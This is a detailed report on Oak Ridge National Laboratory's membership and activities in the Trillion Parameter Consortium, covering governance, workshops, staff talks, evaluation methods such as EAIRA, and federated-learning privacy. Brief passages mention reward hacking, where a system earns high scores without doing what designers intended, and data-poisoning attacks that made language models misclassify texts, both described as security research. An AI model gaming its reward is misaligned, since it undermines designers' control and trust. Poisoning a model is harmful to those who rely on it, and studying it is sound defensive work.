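# Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the Trillion Parameter Consortium

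## What the consortium is and what membership means for Oak Ridge

The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) is an international association of laboratories, universities, supercomputing centres and companies that work on large artificial-intelligence models for science. It was announced publicly on 10 November 2023. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, was a founding partner. ORNL runs Frontier, which was then the world's most powerful supercomputer. Frontier is an exascale machine, meaning it can perform at least a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second.

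A parameter is one of the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A foundation model is one that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many narrower tasks. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are foundation models trained mainly on text. TPC's founders wanted foundation models also trained on scientific papers and code and on experimental data, and they named the consortium after the size they were aiming for, a trillion parameters.

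### The launch and the trillion-parameter mark

Argonne National Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, issued the launch announcement. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *New International Consortium Formed to Create Trustworthy and Reliable Generative AI Models* (2023) contains the full text and the list of partners. In 2023 only the largest commercial systems were approaching a trillion parameters. The founders estimated that training a state-of-the-art model of that size would take months of dedicated time even on an exascale machine and require large teams from several institutions. A trillion parameters was therefore roughly the scale at which publicly funded researchers would have to pool their efforts to keep up.

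The reasoning behind "months" is in the slides of an early meeting, Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Generative AI for Science*. Training costs about six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a trillion parameters and a little over six trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × 10^12 × 6.3 × 10^12 ≈ 4 × 10^25 operations

Aurora, Argonne's exascale machine, would need about 2 × 10^6 seconds for this at 2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 23 days, which the presenters rounded to a month. The assumed speed is twenty times the exascale threshold, so the estimate must be based on the low-precision arithmetic that AI training can use. The presenters expected the month of machine time to take three or four calendar months, since runs of this kind had crashed ten to thirty times before finishing. They also hoped to start with about 30 trillion tokens of data.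 Training on all of it would take nearly five times as much computation.

The trillion-parameter mark no longer separates the largest commercial developers from everyone else. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, has about three trillion parameters. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe. That model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computing than the 2023 sum would suggest. TPC's planners had left open whether their own trillion-parameter model should take that form.

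The launch text listed three aims for the consortium. It would build an open community of researchers who share methods, tools and workflows. It would start and coordinate projects, on a voluntary basis, so that teams did not duplicate each other's work. It would also create a global network of resources and expertise for people who develop or use large-scale AI in science. The second aim was looser still in the early slides, where members would "loosely (voluntarily) coordinate" the building of specific models at specific sites.

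### What a member is

The announcement lists 59 organisations, each with a point of contact. Oak Ridge's is Prasanna Balaprakash, director of the laboratory's AI Initiative, an internal research programme on secure, assured and efficient AI. A "founding partner" of TPC is an organisation on that list. The status cannot have meant much more at the time, because there was no membership procedure yet. According to a note that accompanied the announcement, preserved in SCI Institute's *TPC Announced with Founding Partners*, the consortium was still developing its "governance functions and membership processes". The to-do list in the early slides includes an executive committee, a steering committee and a website.

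Oak Ridge was a member from the consortium's launch, since Balaprakash's name was on the list of 10 November 2023. The laboratory publicised its membership some weeks later, in a statement that Ballard (2023) reprinted on 29 November as *ORNL joins global consortium focused on advancing trustworthy and reliable AI*. The statement's wording, that ORNL "has joined" a consortium of 60 organisations, makes the laboratory sound like a late arrival. A trade report, *ORNL Joins Trillion Parameter Consortium to Develop AI for Scientific Research* (Cooper, 2024), is more misleading because it carried the same news on 24 May 2024, half a year after the event.

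Membership has remained informal since then. *ALCF Resources and Argonne Initiatives in AI for Science* (Martin, 2024) includes slides from October 2024, credited to TPC's executive director Charlie Catlett, that describe an "informal, virtual consortium". *Accelerating AI for Science and Engineering At Scale* (Bernhardt, 2026) reports that by May 2026 membership was open to all qualified organisations worldwide and TPC ran no real recruitment campaign. It lists four ways to join (academic, corporate, platinum and foundation) but lists no fees or duties for them. In practice, a member is an organisation on TPC's list whose people take part in TPC's working groups, meetings and Slack workspace. No published term obliges a member to supply staff or computing time.

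The size of the consortium is hard to state because the threshold for membership is so low. The count for early 2025 comes from a press release by Tabor Communications (2025), the publisher that helped produce TPC's first large conference. One of the two counts for 2026 comes from Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Trillion Parameter Consortium 2026* (2026).

| Date | Organisations | Participants | Source |
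|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after launch, November 2023 | nearly 70 | over 500 on Slack | SCI Institute |
| June 2024 (organisations), October 2024 (participants) | 81 | over 1,000 on Slack | Martin |
| March 2025 | 82 | more than 1,400 | Tabor Communications |
| May 2026 | over 100 | 2,000 | Bernhardt |
| 2026, before the June conference | more than 100 | over 800 "active" | Argonne Leadership Computing Facility |

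Publicity for the 2026 conference gave another figure, more than 1,700 individuals. The figures probably differ because they count different things. The larger ones may include anyone who once opened a Slack account, while Argonne's lower number covers only active participants. This is a guess, as none of the sources defines its terms. The organisation counts also vary. Bernhardt's slides give a total of over 100 but list 89, and the Tabor release gives 82 in its main text and over 100 in its closing description of TPC. The number of people appears to have grown by any of these measures. The number of organisations grew quickly in the first months and then slowly, with a net gain of one between June 2024 and March 2025. None of the counts breaks participants down by employer, so they cannot show how many are from Oak Ridge.

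### Who governs

Three organisations lead the consortium, and Oak Ridge is not one of them. AIwire's *The Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC) Has Cleared the Tower* (2025), the fullest account of the structure, describes an Executive Committee that gives strategic guidance, shapes high-level policy and oversees the membership of organisations. Its seats belong to the three "founding organisations": Argonne, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and RIKEN, the Japanese research institute. Rick Stevens, Mateo Valero and Satoshi Matsuoka held them in March 2025. Oak Ridge is a founding *partner*, not a founding *organisation*. The terms are easy to confuse, and Argonne National Laboratory's *Trillion Parameter Consortium* counts the three founding organisations among the founding partners, which it lists as "Argonne, Barcelona Supercomputing Center, RIKEN and others".

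Two working bodies sit below the committee. The Planning and Strategy Team keeps the calendar, proposes new working groups and helps to organise conferences, hackathons and tutorials. The Technical Steering Group oversees the working groups' technical direction, sets their goals, reviews their progress and tries to keep them from duplicating work. Initial leadership terms last 12 to 18 months.

AIwire names no members of the steering group or the planning team, and says only that the planning team draws on a variety of organisations. Someone from Oak Ridge may sit on either, but this is undocumented. The closest documented role is in Martin's slides, which list Balaprakash as one of three people for the focus area on model architecture and performance, with Rio Yokota of the Tokyo Institute of Technology and Irina Rish of the Université de Montréal. That technical role may or may not have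 carried a place on the steering group.

### A meeting place or a joint builder

Two accounts of TPC's purpose imply different commitments for Oak Ridge. The launch text describes TPC as a "venue" in which several model-building initiatives can cooperate while each keeps its own goals. EuroTPC, an EU-funded project to strengthen Europe's part in the consortium, has an entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS. That entry, *Uniting Europe to shape the future of open AI*, defines TPC's ambition as building openly available LLMs that rival the largest private ones, through a coordinated effort among partners around the world. If TPC is a joint building effort, Oak Ridge would owe a share of the work and could claim a share of the result, whereas membership in a venue would mean comparing notes with other laboratories while working on its own models.

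The EU's more ambitious account has a basis in other sources. The early slides open with the wish to build the world's most powerful foundation models for science, and say the founders created TPC "to help do this". AIwire lists joint training of large models among the areas of collaboration that working groups had identified. It also says TPC has the computing capability to create its own foundation models, because member organisations manage nine of the world's ten fastest supercomputers.

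But those machines and the models belong to the members. The early slides separate common efforts, such as data preparation, from "specific model building efforts" such as AuroraGPT and GPT Fugaku, each named after one site's supercomputer. Martin describes AuroraGPT as Argonne-led, with outside collaborators. The three governing bodies that AIwire describes can set policy, admit members, plan events and steer working groups. Nothing in their remits lets them assign a member's computing time or direct its staff, which a body in charge of building one shared model would need to do. On this evidence, TPC is a venue from which its founders hope very large open models will emerge.

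EuroTPC's budget fits that conclusion. The EU is contributing €1,498,875 to the project, which runs from May 2026 to April 2029, according to *New EuroHPC Project to Strengthen Europe’s Role in AI for Science* (2026), a press release from EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. Five institutions share the work, led by Barcelona. Half a million euros a year can pay for the project's listed objectives, which include a TPC office in Europe, advisory boards, a roadmap and support for European participants, but not for a rival to the largest private models. The press release describes TPC more modestly than the database entry does, as an initiative for open and collaborative research on AI for science.

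One of EuroTPC's tasks also suggests that ordinary members have little say. The Finnish computing centre CSC, a founding partner like Oak Ridge, leads the work of making sure that EU views count in TPC's strategic decisions, according to CSC's *EuroTPC*. Europe would hardly need a funded project for this if membership brought real influence, particularly as Barcelona already has a seat on the Executive Committee.

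### What Oak Ridge offered

In its joining statement, reprinted by Ballard, ORNL writes enthusiastically about what it could contribute. It cites its more than 300 researchers who use AI on problems important to the Department of Energy, as well as Frontier, which it says was built partly for energy-efficient, scalable AI. It also presents its mission of safe, trustworthy and energy-efficient AI as a natural match for the consortium's goals. Balaprakash added that ORNL "expects to be a critical resource for the consortium going forward".

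The laboratory also had a long history of AI work to draw on. A timeline in slides by Balaprakash (2024) starts with the Oak Ridge Applied Artificial Intelligence Project in 1979. By 1981 the laboratory was applying AI to spectroscopy, environmental management, nuclear fuel reprocessing and help with programming, and robotics followed in 1983.

In early slides, TPC's organisers listed Oak Ridge with Argonne, Brookhaven, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest as the laboratories that would curate data, design evaluations and scale up models. The software plan included libraries tuned to Frontier's processors as well as Aurora's, and the breakout groups were to recommend model configurations for a list of target machines that included Frontier.

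These are all expectations. The joining statement, the launch text and the consortium's slides don't specify a sum of money, a number of staff assigned to TPC or a block of time on Frontier. The strongest phrase, "critical resource", describes what ORNL foresaw and falls short of a promise.

Promising computing time would have been awkward anyway. Under the common rules for the Department of Energy's user facilities, which Martin summarises, researchers of any organisation or nationality can apply to use the big machines through peer-reviewed proposals. A quicker discretionary route covers project preparation and immediate needs, and accounts for a fifth of the time at Argonne's computing centre, the sister of Oak Ridge's. A TPC team that wanted to use Frontier would presumably have to apply in the same way. Membership would not include computing time, though it might help the team find collaborators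 who know the machine.

The only sign that ORNL may have contributed money is its logo, which appears among the institutional sponsors on the Trillion Parameter Consortium's 2025 conference site and its 2026 site, both times beside the logos of Argonne, Berkeley Lab and RIKEN. Neither site lists an amount, and the sponsorship may have been in kind.

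## What Oak Ridge staff have done in the consortium's workshops

Oak Ridge's visible contribution to TPC is the time its researchers have spent on the consortium's meetings. They have given talks, which take an accepted proposal and a few minutes on stage, and organised sessions, which involves finding speakers and steering a discussion. Leading a working group takes more sustained effort, because the leader has to keep a collaboration going between meetings, and there is one sign that Oak Ridge staff have had such a role. There is no known paper, dataset or piece of software that they have made through TPC with people from other member organisations.

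### How the consortium works between and at its meetings

TPC does its regular work in working groups on subjects such as training data, model architecture and evaluation. The groups' members have collaborated online since 2023, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which hosted a workshop in 2024. The groups present their work and look for new collaborators at in-person meetings.

A typical session at the 2025 conference lasted 90 minutes, with four to six "lightning talks" followed by discussion. BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Preview* (2025) counts 30 such sessions across six rooms. Working groups ran some of them. Others were informal "birds of a feather" sessions for people with a shared interest, and the organisers expected several of these to become working groups.

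Lightning talks were not hard to get, since the programme encouraged every participant to propose one. ACCESS's *TPC25* (2025) invited people to bring postdocs and students, and offered their teams the chance to give updates on their work. A short talk at TPC is therefore weak evidence of a laboratory's commitment.

Hackathons and tutorials are mainly for newcomers. In 2025, hackathon teams of three mixed beginners with experienced developers. Each team built a simple AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions such as looking up a paper's reference number. AIwire (2025) reports that the teams could use pooled computing credits for Nvidia and Cerebras hardware and had mentors from Argonne, Berkeley Lab and the sponsoring companies. Tutorials held at the same time covered fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on narrower data, and retrieval-augmented generation,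 in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

### The meetings of 2024

The first meeting with a known Oak Ridge role took place in Sydney from 19 to 21 February 2024, as part of the SupercomputingAsia conference. Its purpose was to bring people who build and use large models together with people who run large computers. SupercomputingAsia's *Trillion Parameter Consortium (TPC)* (2024) sets out a day of tutorials, a morning hackathon on language models for science, and a morning of parallel discussions on data, model architecture and federated learning. (In federated learning, several sites train one model by sharing model updates while their data stay at home.)

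Oak Ridge's Balaprakash helped organise the meeting as one of nine members of its programme committee, four of whom came from Argonne. None of the seven people who led the discussions came from Oak Ridge.

TPC's next workshop was a four-hour session on 16 May 2024 at ISC, the annual supercomputing conference in Germany. The organisers wanted to introduce the consortium's structure, show early collaborations and attract early- and mid-career scientists. Trillion Parameter Consortium (2024) lists ten speakers, none from Oak Ridge. Seven came from the three organisations that lead TPC, which suits an introductory event.

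A larger workshop followed in Barcelona from 19 to 21 June 2024, to develop a shared vision for generative AI in science and bring in European researchers. After an optional tutorial on language models, plenary talks alternated with parallel sessions. People active in the matching working groups organised each theme. Oak Ridge staff may have taken part, but the host's description contains no names, so no role is known.

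The same goes for the workshop at SC24, the American supercomputing conference of November 2024. The workshop received 33 submissions, 13 of which led to presentations, and drew an audience of nearly 200 (Catlett, Gagliardi and colleagues, 2025, *Frontiers in Generative AI for HPC Science and Engineering*).

### San Jose, July 2025

TPC25, the consortium's first large all-hands conference, ran from 28 to 31 July 2025 in San Jose, California. Its organisers wanted to recruit contributors, give them a wider view of the field and start new projects. The programme, Trillion Parameter Consortium's *Sessions* (2025), has seven Oak Ridge researchers in it, far more than any other TPC meeting is known to have had. With Sydney added, the known Oak Ridge roles are these:

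| Person | Meeting | Role | Kind of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasanna Balaprakash | Sydney, 2024 | Member of the programme committee | Organising |
| Prasanna Balaprakash | TPC25 | Plenary talk on the AI Initiative | Speaking |
| Prasanna Balaprakash | TPC25 | Short talk on language models in nuclear energy research | Speaking |
| Heidi Hanson | TPC25 | One of five organisers of the life-sciences track | Organising |
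| Feiyi Wang and Sahil Tyagi | TPC25 | Co-organisers of the federated-learning session | Organising |
| Olivera Kotevska | TPC25 | Short talk on federated learning on Frontier | Speaking |
| Rafael Ferreira da Silva | TPC25 | Short talk on linked autonomous laboratories | Speaking |
| Keita Teranishi | TPC25 | Short talk on ChatHPC | Speaking |

Press coverage confirms that the plenary talk took place. The only evidence for the other roles at San Jose is the conference programme, and programmes can change at the last minute.

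Oak Ridge had four short talks in the programme, about as many as the other national laboratories that don't lead TPC. Los Alamos had five and Berkeley Lab had three, while Argonne had about 40.

Balaprakash gave a plenary talk on 30 July in a session on multimodal data, evaluation and models other than LLMs. The AI Initiative then had 15 projects and roughly 50 researchers, according to AIwire's *TPC25 Highlights AI's Expanding Role* (2025). Balaprakash said that two years earlier the laboratory had looked for work that advances in industry would not make irrelevant. It settled on kinds of data "where industry will not play a major role", such as simulations of nuclear fusion, in which quantities change over space and time.

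With this choice, Oak Ridge departed slightly from TPC's original ambition. The largest model of space-and-time data that Balaprakash described had 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the trillion in the consortium's name.

One example in the talk, which had little to do with model size, concerned TOPAZ, an instrument at Oak Ridge's Spallation Neutron Source for studying materials with neutron beams. Its detector produces large amounts of data, and a run normally continues for a fixed time even if the later measurements add little. Balaprakash's team was connecting the detector to Frontier, where 4,000 graphics processors could analyse the data within seconds. A model then predicts how the measurement will turn out. If the prediction is good enough, the scientists can stop early and give the instrument to the next user. They need to know when the model is reliable, which is one reason the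 talk emphasised uncertainty quantification, the methods for estimating how far a model's answer may be off.

Heidi Hanson organised the life-sciences track with two colleagues from Argonne, one from Barcelona and one from Berkeley Lab. It had three sessions, on cancer, on AI agents and foundation models, and on biology more broadly. The organisers hoped to start collaborations on shared evaluation datasets and ways of sharing models. They also wanted to discuss bias and safety in biological data, and agents that could help run a laboratory.

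None of the track's ten talks had an Oak Ridge speaker, so Hanson's role was to bring other people's work together. The programme does not label the track a birds-of-a-feather session, so an established working group may have organised it. If so, Hanson was probably involved in that group, though not necessarily as its leader.

Feiyi Wang and Sahil Tyagi shared a single place among the organisers of the federated-learning session, alongside people from Argonne, Barcelona and the Japanese institute AIST. The session covered training foundation models across national borders and the obstacles in computing, networks, coordination and policy. Kotevska's talk, one of seven, was about privacy-preserving training on Frontier, which shows Oak Ridge's interest in the subject. This was a birds-of-a-feather session, so organising it did not mean leading a working group, though TPC had also held a discussion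 on the subject in Sydney.

**Linked autonomous laboratories.** In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots or automated instruments carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. In a talk at a TPC session on scientific data, Ferreira da Silva proposed a "grassroots network" of such laboratories and a community roadmap for connecting them. A laboratory that makes a new material could then pass it, or the data about it, to one better equipped to measure its properties. Many institutions would first have to agree on common ways to describe experiments and exchange data.

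Oak Ridge also promoted the idea at its own SMC 25 conference. In the conference programme (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025), Ferreira da Silva and a colleague, Ben Mintz, introduce a session on autonomous laboratories. One of the speakers, Michela Taufer of the University of Tennessee, spoke about a data partnership with Oak Ridge. She also had a talk of the same title at TPC25.

ChatHPC is an Oak Ridge project to provide AI assistance with programming for high-performance computing (HPC), the kind done on supercomputers, and with the software around it. Programs for these machines have to divide their work among thousands of processors, and programmers rely on specialised libraries and tools to do it. Teranishi presented ChatHPC in a session on AI for software engineering. Neighbouring talks covered automatically rewriting code to save energy and translating programs between languages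 for which little training data exists. The shortage of training data probably affects ChatHPC as well, since far less supercomputer code than ordinary code is available for a model to learn from.

The only sign that an Oak Ridge researcher led a working group is that Balaprakash was one of three people listed for model architecture and performance in 2024. The San Jose programme lists Rio Yokota, another of the three, and Murali Emani of Argonne for that group's three sessions. Balaprakash's term may have ended by then, or Balaprakash may have let others run the sessions.

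### The meetings since San Jose

TPC's next workshop at the American supercomputing conference took place at SC25 in St. Louis in November 2025. It covered methods for training and evaluating models for science, among other subjects. SC25 (2025) lists five organisers, from Argonne, Barcelona, the Italian computing centre CINECA and the Institute of Science Tokyo. Of the twelve technical talks, one was by researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Florida International University, one by researchers at the University of Illinois, and one by researchers at Temple University and Argonne. Someone from Oak Ridge may have co-written one of the other nine, but no Oak Ridge role is known.

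Lack of interest in SC25 cannot explain this, because Oak Ridge staff helped to organise ten other workshops there, on subjects from digital twins to quantum computing. The SC25 programme (2025) also includes a talk on AI agents for autonomous experiments at Oak Ridge's own facilities, a subject close to Ferreira da Silva's. That talk was part of XLOOP, a workshop with no stated connection with TPC. The consortium's workshop was one of many places where Oak Ridge researchers could present their work.

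TPC26, the second all-hands conference, met in Baltimore from 31 May to 3 June 2026. Its theme was collaboration between industry and publicly funded research. Bernhardt reports that the organisers planned for 500 people, 40 breakout sessions and seven tutorials. The Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC26* (2026) lists five keynote speakers, none of them from Oak Ridge. They came from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, Argonne, RIKEN and the University of Washington.

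Oak Ridge researchers may well have spoken in the breakout sessions, which had room for more than 150 short talks and informal meetings, but the most detailed public list, from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), covers only Argonne's own contributions. Kibaek Kim and Ravi Madduri had a session on trustworthy federated learning, and Arvind Ramanathan had one on self-driving laboratories. Oak Ridge had taken up both subjects earlier in San Jose.

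Later that month, on 26 June, TPC held its third workshop at ISC, in Hamburg. ISC (2026) describes the workshop's subject as the mismatch between the largest AI models and the supercomputers available to scientists, whose scheduling, storage and networks were designed for other work. According to *Call for Submissions* (Emani, 2026), anyone could propose a 15-minute talk by sending in a single page. The organisers signed the call only as Javier, Gokcen, Murali and Eduardo. At least two of them were from Barcelona and Argonne, and no Oak Ridge role is known.

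### Joint projects and their products

After San Jose, TPC's leaders tried to move from exchanging talks to building things together. Trillion Parameter Consortium's *TPC Breakout Descriptions* (2025) sets out six possible projects:

- a shared collection of scientific training data, with computing infrastructure to go with it
- an open model at the scale of the most capable commercial ones
- an open AI system combining such models with simulators and experiments
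- the software needed to build both
- demanding applications on which to test them
- an open set of tools for evaluating models for science

The open model would involve closer coordination than the consortium's early plans, because it would use computers and data at many partner institutions. Frontier would be an obvious candidate for one of those computers, but there is no public sign that Oak Ridge has offered time on it, or that any Oak Ridge staff lead one of the six projects.

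Volunteers first worked on the proposals at a hackathon in Chicago on 25 and 26 September 2025. Trillion Parameter Consortium (2025) limited it to 50 or 60 people and asked that only those willing to help lead a project attend. Quarterly hackathons were to follow, starting in Osaka in January 2026. In November, SC25's *An Update on TPC-Coordinated Global Collaborative Projects* (2025) described the leaders as still "organizing and incubating" the projects. A panel at TPC26 reported on TPC collaborations. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility mentions participants from Argonne, RIKEN and industry.

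Teaching material from the meetings includes the Trillion Parameter Consortium's *AI Evaluation Tutorial* (2026), whose slides start with the basics of how language models work. Four Argonne scientists were due to teach a tutorial on that subject in Baltimore.

No paper, dataset or software package is known to have come out of a session that Oak Ridge staff organised or spoke in. The nearest candidate is *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), whose title matches Balaprakash's short talk at TPC25. ("Frontier" here means leading commercial models such as ChatGPT, not the supercomputer.) But the paper reports on a one-day workshop at Oak Ridge and dates from June 2025, a month before TPC25 met in San Jose. Ferreira da Silva's roadmap would need many institutions to agree, so it is almost necessarily joint work, but nothing connects its origin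 to TPC.

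## What "trustworthy" means to the consortium and to Oak Ridge

TPC and Oak Ridge both promise "trustworthy" AI, but people at the two organisations use the word for several different properties. A model can have one of these and lack the others:

- **Scientific reliability:** the model's answers are correct and hold up when other people check them.
- **Calibrated uncertainty:** the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.
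- **Security and privacy:** outsiders cannot tamper with the model or extract confidential data from it.
- **Lack of bias:** the model does not work systematically worse for some people or places.
- **Safety:** the model does not behave harmfully, and people cannot easily use it to do harm.

Reliability and calibration help a scientist decide whether to believe an answer. Safety also covers cases where the answer is correct but the person asking has bad intentions.

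### What the consortium has promised

The 2023 launch announcement promised "trustworthy and reliable" generative models. For scientific tools, this most naturally means correct answers. Argonne National Laboratory later wrote that TPC's systems should meet "high standards of bias mitigation, trustworthiness, and goal alignment". Its page is undated but mentions over 80 member organisations, so it was probably written in mid-2024 or later. "Goal alignment" usually means that a system pursues the goals its designers intended, which would be a matter of safety. Argonne doesn't define the term or suggest a test for it.

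TPC's evaluation working group, Model Skills, Reasoning, and Trust Evaluation (EVAL), has been more specific. Its leaders at the 2025 conference were Franck Cappello and Sandeep Madireddy of Argonne and Javier Aula-Blasco of Barcelona. In the programme, Trillion Parameter Consortium, they planned to discuss how to evaluate the "skills, trustworthiness, and safety" of models for science. They evidently saw safety as separate from trustworthiness.

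One of EVAL's four sessions was called "UQ (uncertainty quantification) and Safety". Judging by their titles, two of its five talks were about uncertainty, including how it builds up when an AI agent makes several decisions in a row. Two were about safety, and one proposed testing models inside protected hardware. None of the speakers came from Oak Ridge. Bias came up elsewhere at the conference, for example in a plenary talk on models of geographic data that may not transfer from one region to another.

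### EAIRA, the most detailed method

The most fully worked-out method presented in EVAL's sessions is EAIRA, short for "Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants". Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, describe it as the work of Argonne's AuroraGPT project. None of the authors is from Oak Ridge. EAIRA combines four kinds of test, which become more realistic and more laborious to interpret:

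| Method | How it works | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Software marks answers that test recall and simple reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85% on a set of 4,425 astronomy questions |
| Open responses | Experts or test programs mark free text or code | The best models solved 7.7% of 80 research coding problems |
| Lab-style experiments | An expert works through a research problem with several models and grades each reply | GPT-4o needed five prompts to reach the key insight in a computing problem, and o1-preview needed one |
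| Field-style experiments | Software analyses many conversations between scientists and a model | After a session with 180 recorded conversations, 21% of researchers rated the model's solutions as notably novel |

These models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date. The first two rows still give a good reason to use several methods, since a model that did well on astronomy questions could fail nearly all the coding problems. The realistic tests also have weaknesses. Two researchers spent five or six hours analyzing a lab-style experiment. Another language model judged the field-style analysis, and Cappello and colleagues warn that such judges tend to be too generous.

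EAIRA also covers uncertainty. Chemists can write the same molecule as several different strings of text, so the team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about a molecule in more than one notation and repeated each question many times. The team took variation in a model's answers as a sign of uncertainty. Both models did poorly at predicting chemical reactions, but the spread of their answers was a good guide to which ones were wrong, so a user could have told when to distrust them. The spread scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones.

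CHEMRISK, a safety benchmark developed with experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, tests whether a model can interpret chemical structures, predict properties that matter in explosives, and work out how to synthesise molecules. On a small subset, o1 got every design question right and GPT-4o got 40%. Unlike in the rest of EAIRA, a high score is a cause for concern. Cappello and colleagues call CHEMRISK a proof of concept and don't set a score at which a developer should withhold a model.

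### Oak Ridge's three headings

Oak Ridge's AI Initiative organises its research under three headings. Balaprakash (2025), in *Advancing Scalable and Trustworthy Foundational Models for Science*, divides them as follows:

- **Secure:** alignment, cybersecurity and robustness
- **Assured:** validation and verification, uncertainty, and causal reasoning
- **Efficient:** scalability, "edge" computing (running models close to the instruments) and new AI hardware

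In *ORNL's AI Initiative*, an earlier, undated set of slides by Balaprakash, the second heading was "trustworthy", with the same three topics under it. At Oak Ridge, then, a trustworthy model is mainly one whose answers scientists can check, whose likely error they know and whose reasoning they can follow. EAIRA defines trustworthiness as "alignment with ethical and safety standards". The two laboratories therefore use the word for different items on the list above.

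Balaprakash argues in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Turning AI into something we can trust* that no model is trustworthy in every case, so a model should alert its user when it isn't. This is useful at the TOPAZ neutron instrument, where Balaprakash estimates in slides that stopping measurements early could save around 30% of the experiment time. Causal reasoning is less advanced. Georgia Tourassi, who heads computing at the laboratory, had not seen "tremendous progress" in the field on understanding how models reach their answers.

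Safety has no heading of its own, and the closest topic is alignment. The earlier slides illustrate alignment with OpenAI's work on faulty reward functions, which let a system earn a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Those slides also list safety as a grand challenge of AI and fairness as something developers should consider.

A separate unit, the Center for AI Security Research, handles most of the work on misuse. Directed by Edmon Begoli, it studies threats to AI systems as well as threats from them, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes three lines of work. The first is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Begoli's team has used it to make language models misclassify certain texts. The second is evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the input. The team changed a passport photo so that it still looked like Begoli to a person but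 like someone else to a biometric scanner. The third is deepfakes. A colleague made a convincing fake video of Begoli in two hours for about $20.

There is no known link between the center and TPC. Begoli is not in the 2025 conference programme, and none of the Oak Ridge talks there had a title about attacks on AI or its misuse.

### Testing language models on nuclear research

EVAL's opening session included Balaprakash's short talk on nuclear energy. The matching paper, *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy*, describes a workshop where 14 teams of Oak Ridge researchers spent 1 May 2025 using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on problems in fusion and fission. Each team chose its own problem, refined its prompts as it went and used its own expertise to judge the answers.

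The models were good at summarising literature, finding gaps in research and planning work. One team, with ChatGPT's help, wrote a concept paper for a fusion model in a few hours. Another team's model for predicting material damage fitted the data well (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit), although the AI's Python code was troublesome. No team ended the day with code ready for real use. Some answers contained wrong physical values or faulty citations, and the materials team got no truly new alloys.

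This work contributes to scientific reliability. As in EAIRA's lab-style experiments, experts worked on real problems, but without the common prompts and grades used there. The teams had different tasks and no comparison group working without AI, so the results can't be used to rank the models or measure how much time they saved. The results are best read as experienced people's impressions of the models available in spring 2025.

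The workshop did not test for misuse. Its teams counted the models' inability to write working input for export-controlled reactor software as a limitation, but someone worried about the spread of nuclear expertise might be relieved by it.

### Federated learning and what it leaves exposed

In federated learning, the model updates that institutions exchange can still reveal some of their data. Olivera Kotevska works on this weakness. One defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record or participant has much influence on the result.

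Kotevska's San Jose talk was probably based on the study in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Scalable Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Leadership-Class Systems* (2026). Kotevska's team fine-tuned existing models with up to 96 participants, or "clients", on an exascale machine, presumably Frontier. They varied the model size and the mix of data, let clients drop out, and added noise to protect privacy. Accuracy remained stable, and communication was the main obstacle to scaling up.

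*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (Kotevska, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports that communication time rose from about 33 seconds per round to 275 seconds as the number of clients increased to 96. The messages were no larger, so the extra time came from waiting for other clients. The delay is also a possible privacy leak, because anyone who can time the rounds may be able to infer who is taking part. A hospital's or company's participation may itself be confidential.

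They define protection against this with a bound:

Pr(what an observer sees | the institution took part) ≤ e^ε × Pr(what an observer sees | it did not)

A smaller ε lets the observer learn less. At ε = 0.1, the institution's participation can make anything the observer sees at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. Kotevska and colleagues offer this as a target, and their worked example lists no deployed method that meets it.

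The Department of Energy's summary concludes that private federated learning is feasible at large scale "without accuracy loss". That is hard to assess because the summary doesn't state how much noise the team added, and weak noise reduces accuracy only slightly. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, stating that privacy controls can seriously reduce a model's usefulness and that the methods for easing this trade-off have so far worked only in controlled settings.

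### Does Oak Ridge's mission strengthen the consortium's?

When Oak Ridge joined TPC, it suggested that its mission would strengthen the consortium's goals. For that to happen, the two organisations would need shared definitions, Oak Ridge would need a way to get its methods to other members, and members would need to adopt them.

EVAL and the AI Initiative both treat uncertainty and validation as central, but they define "trustworthy" differently, and neither has published a clear definition of "alignment". Kotevska's privacy paper suggests a way to make such terms more precise. Under its scheme, a privacy claim must state what is protected, from whom, through which channel, what may be disclosed, what the guarantee is and what evidence supports it. The scheme deliberately excludes safety and fairness, which need different guarantees. TPC has no known equivalent for its own claims about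 trust.

A channel does exist, at least for privacy. Oak Ridge's public code repository holds the materials from the Baltimore session on trustworthy federated learning. *From Pilots to Production*, which appeared that September, draws on five talks from the session and proposes a TPC working group on the subject. Its twelve authors include three from Oak Ridge, along with people from Argonne, Sandia and the company Flower Labs. Oak Ridge staff have otherwise published little through TPC.

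Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Foundation Models* lists Kotevska as a co-investigator on a project with Argonne, Brookhaven and two universities. These researchers would probably be exchanging methods even without TPC.

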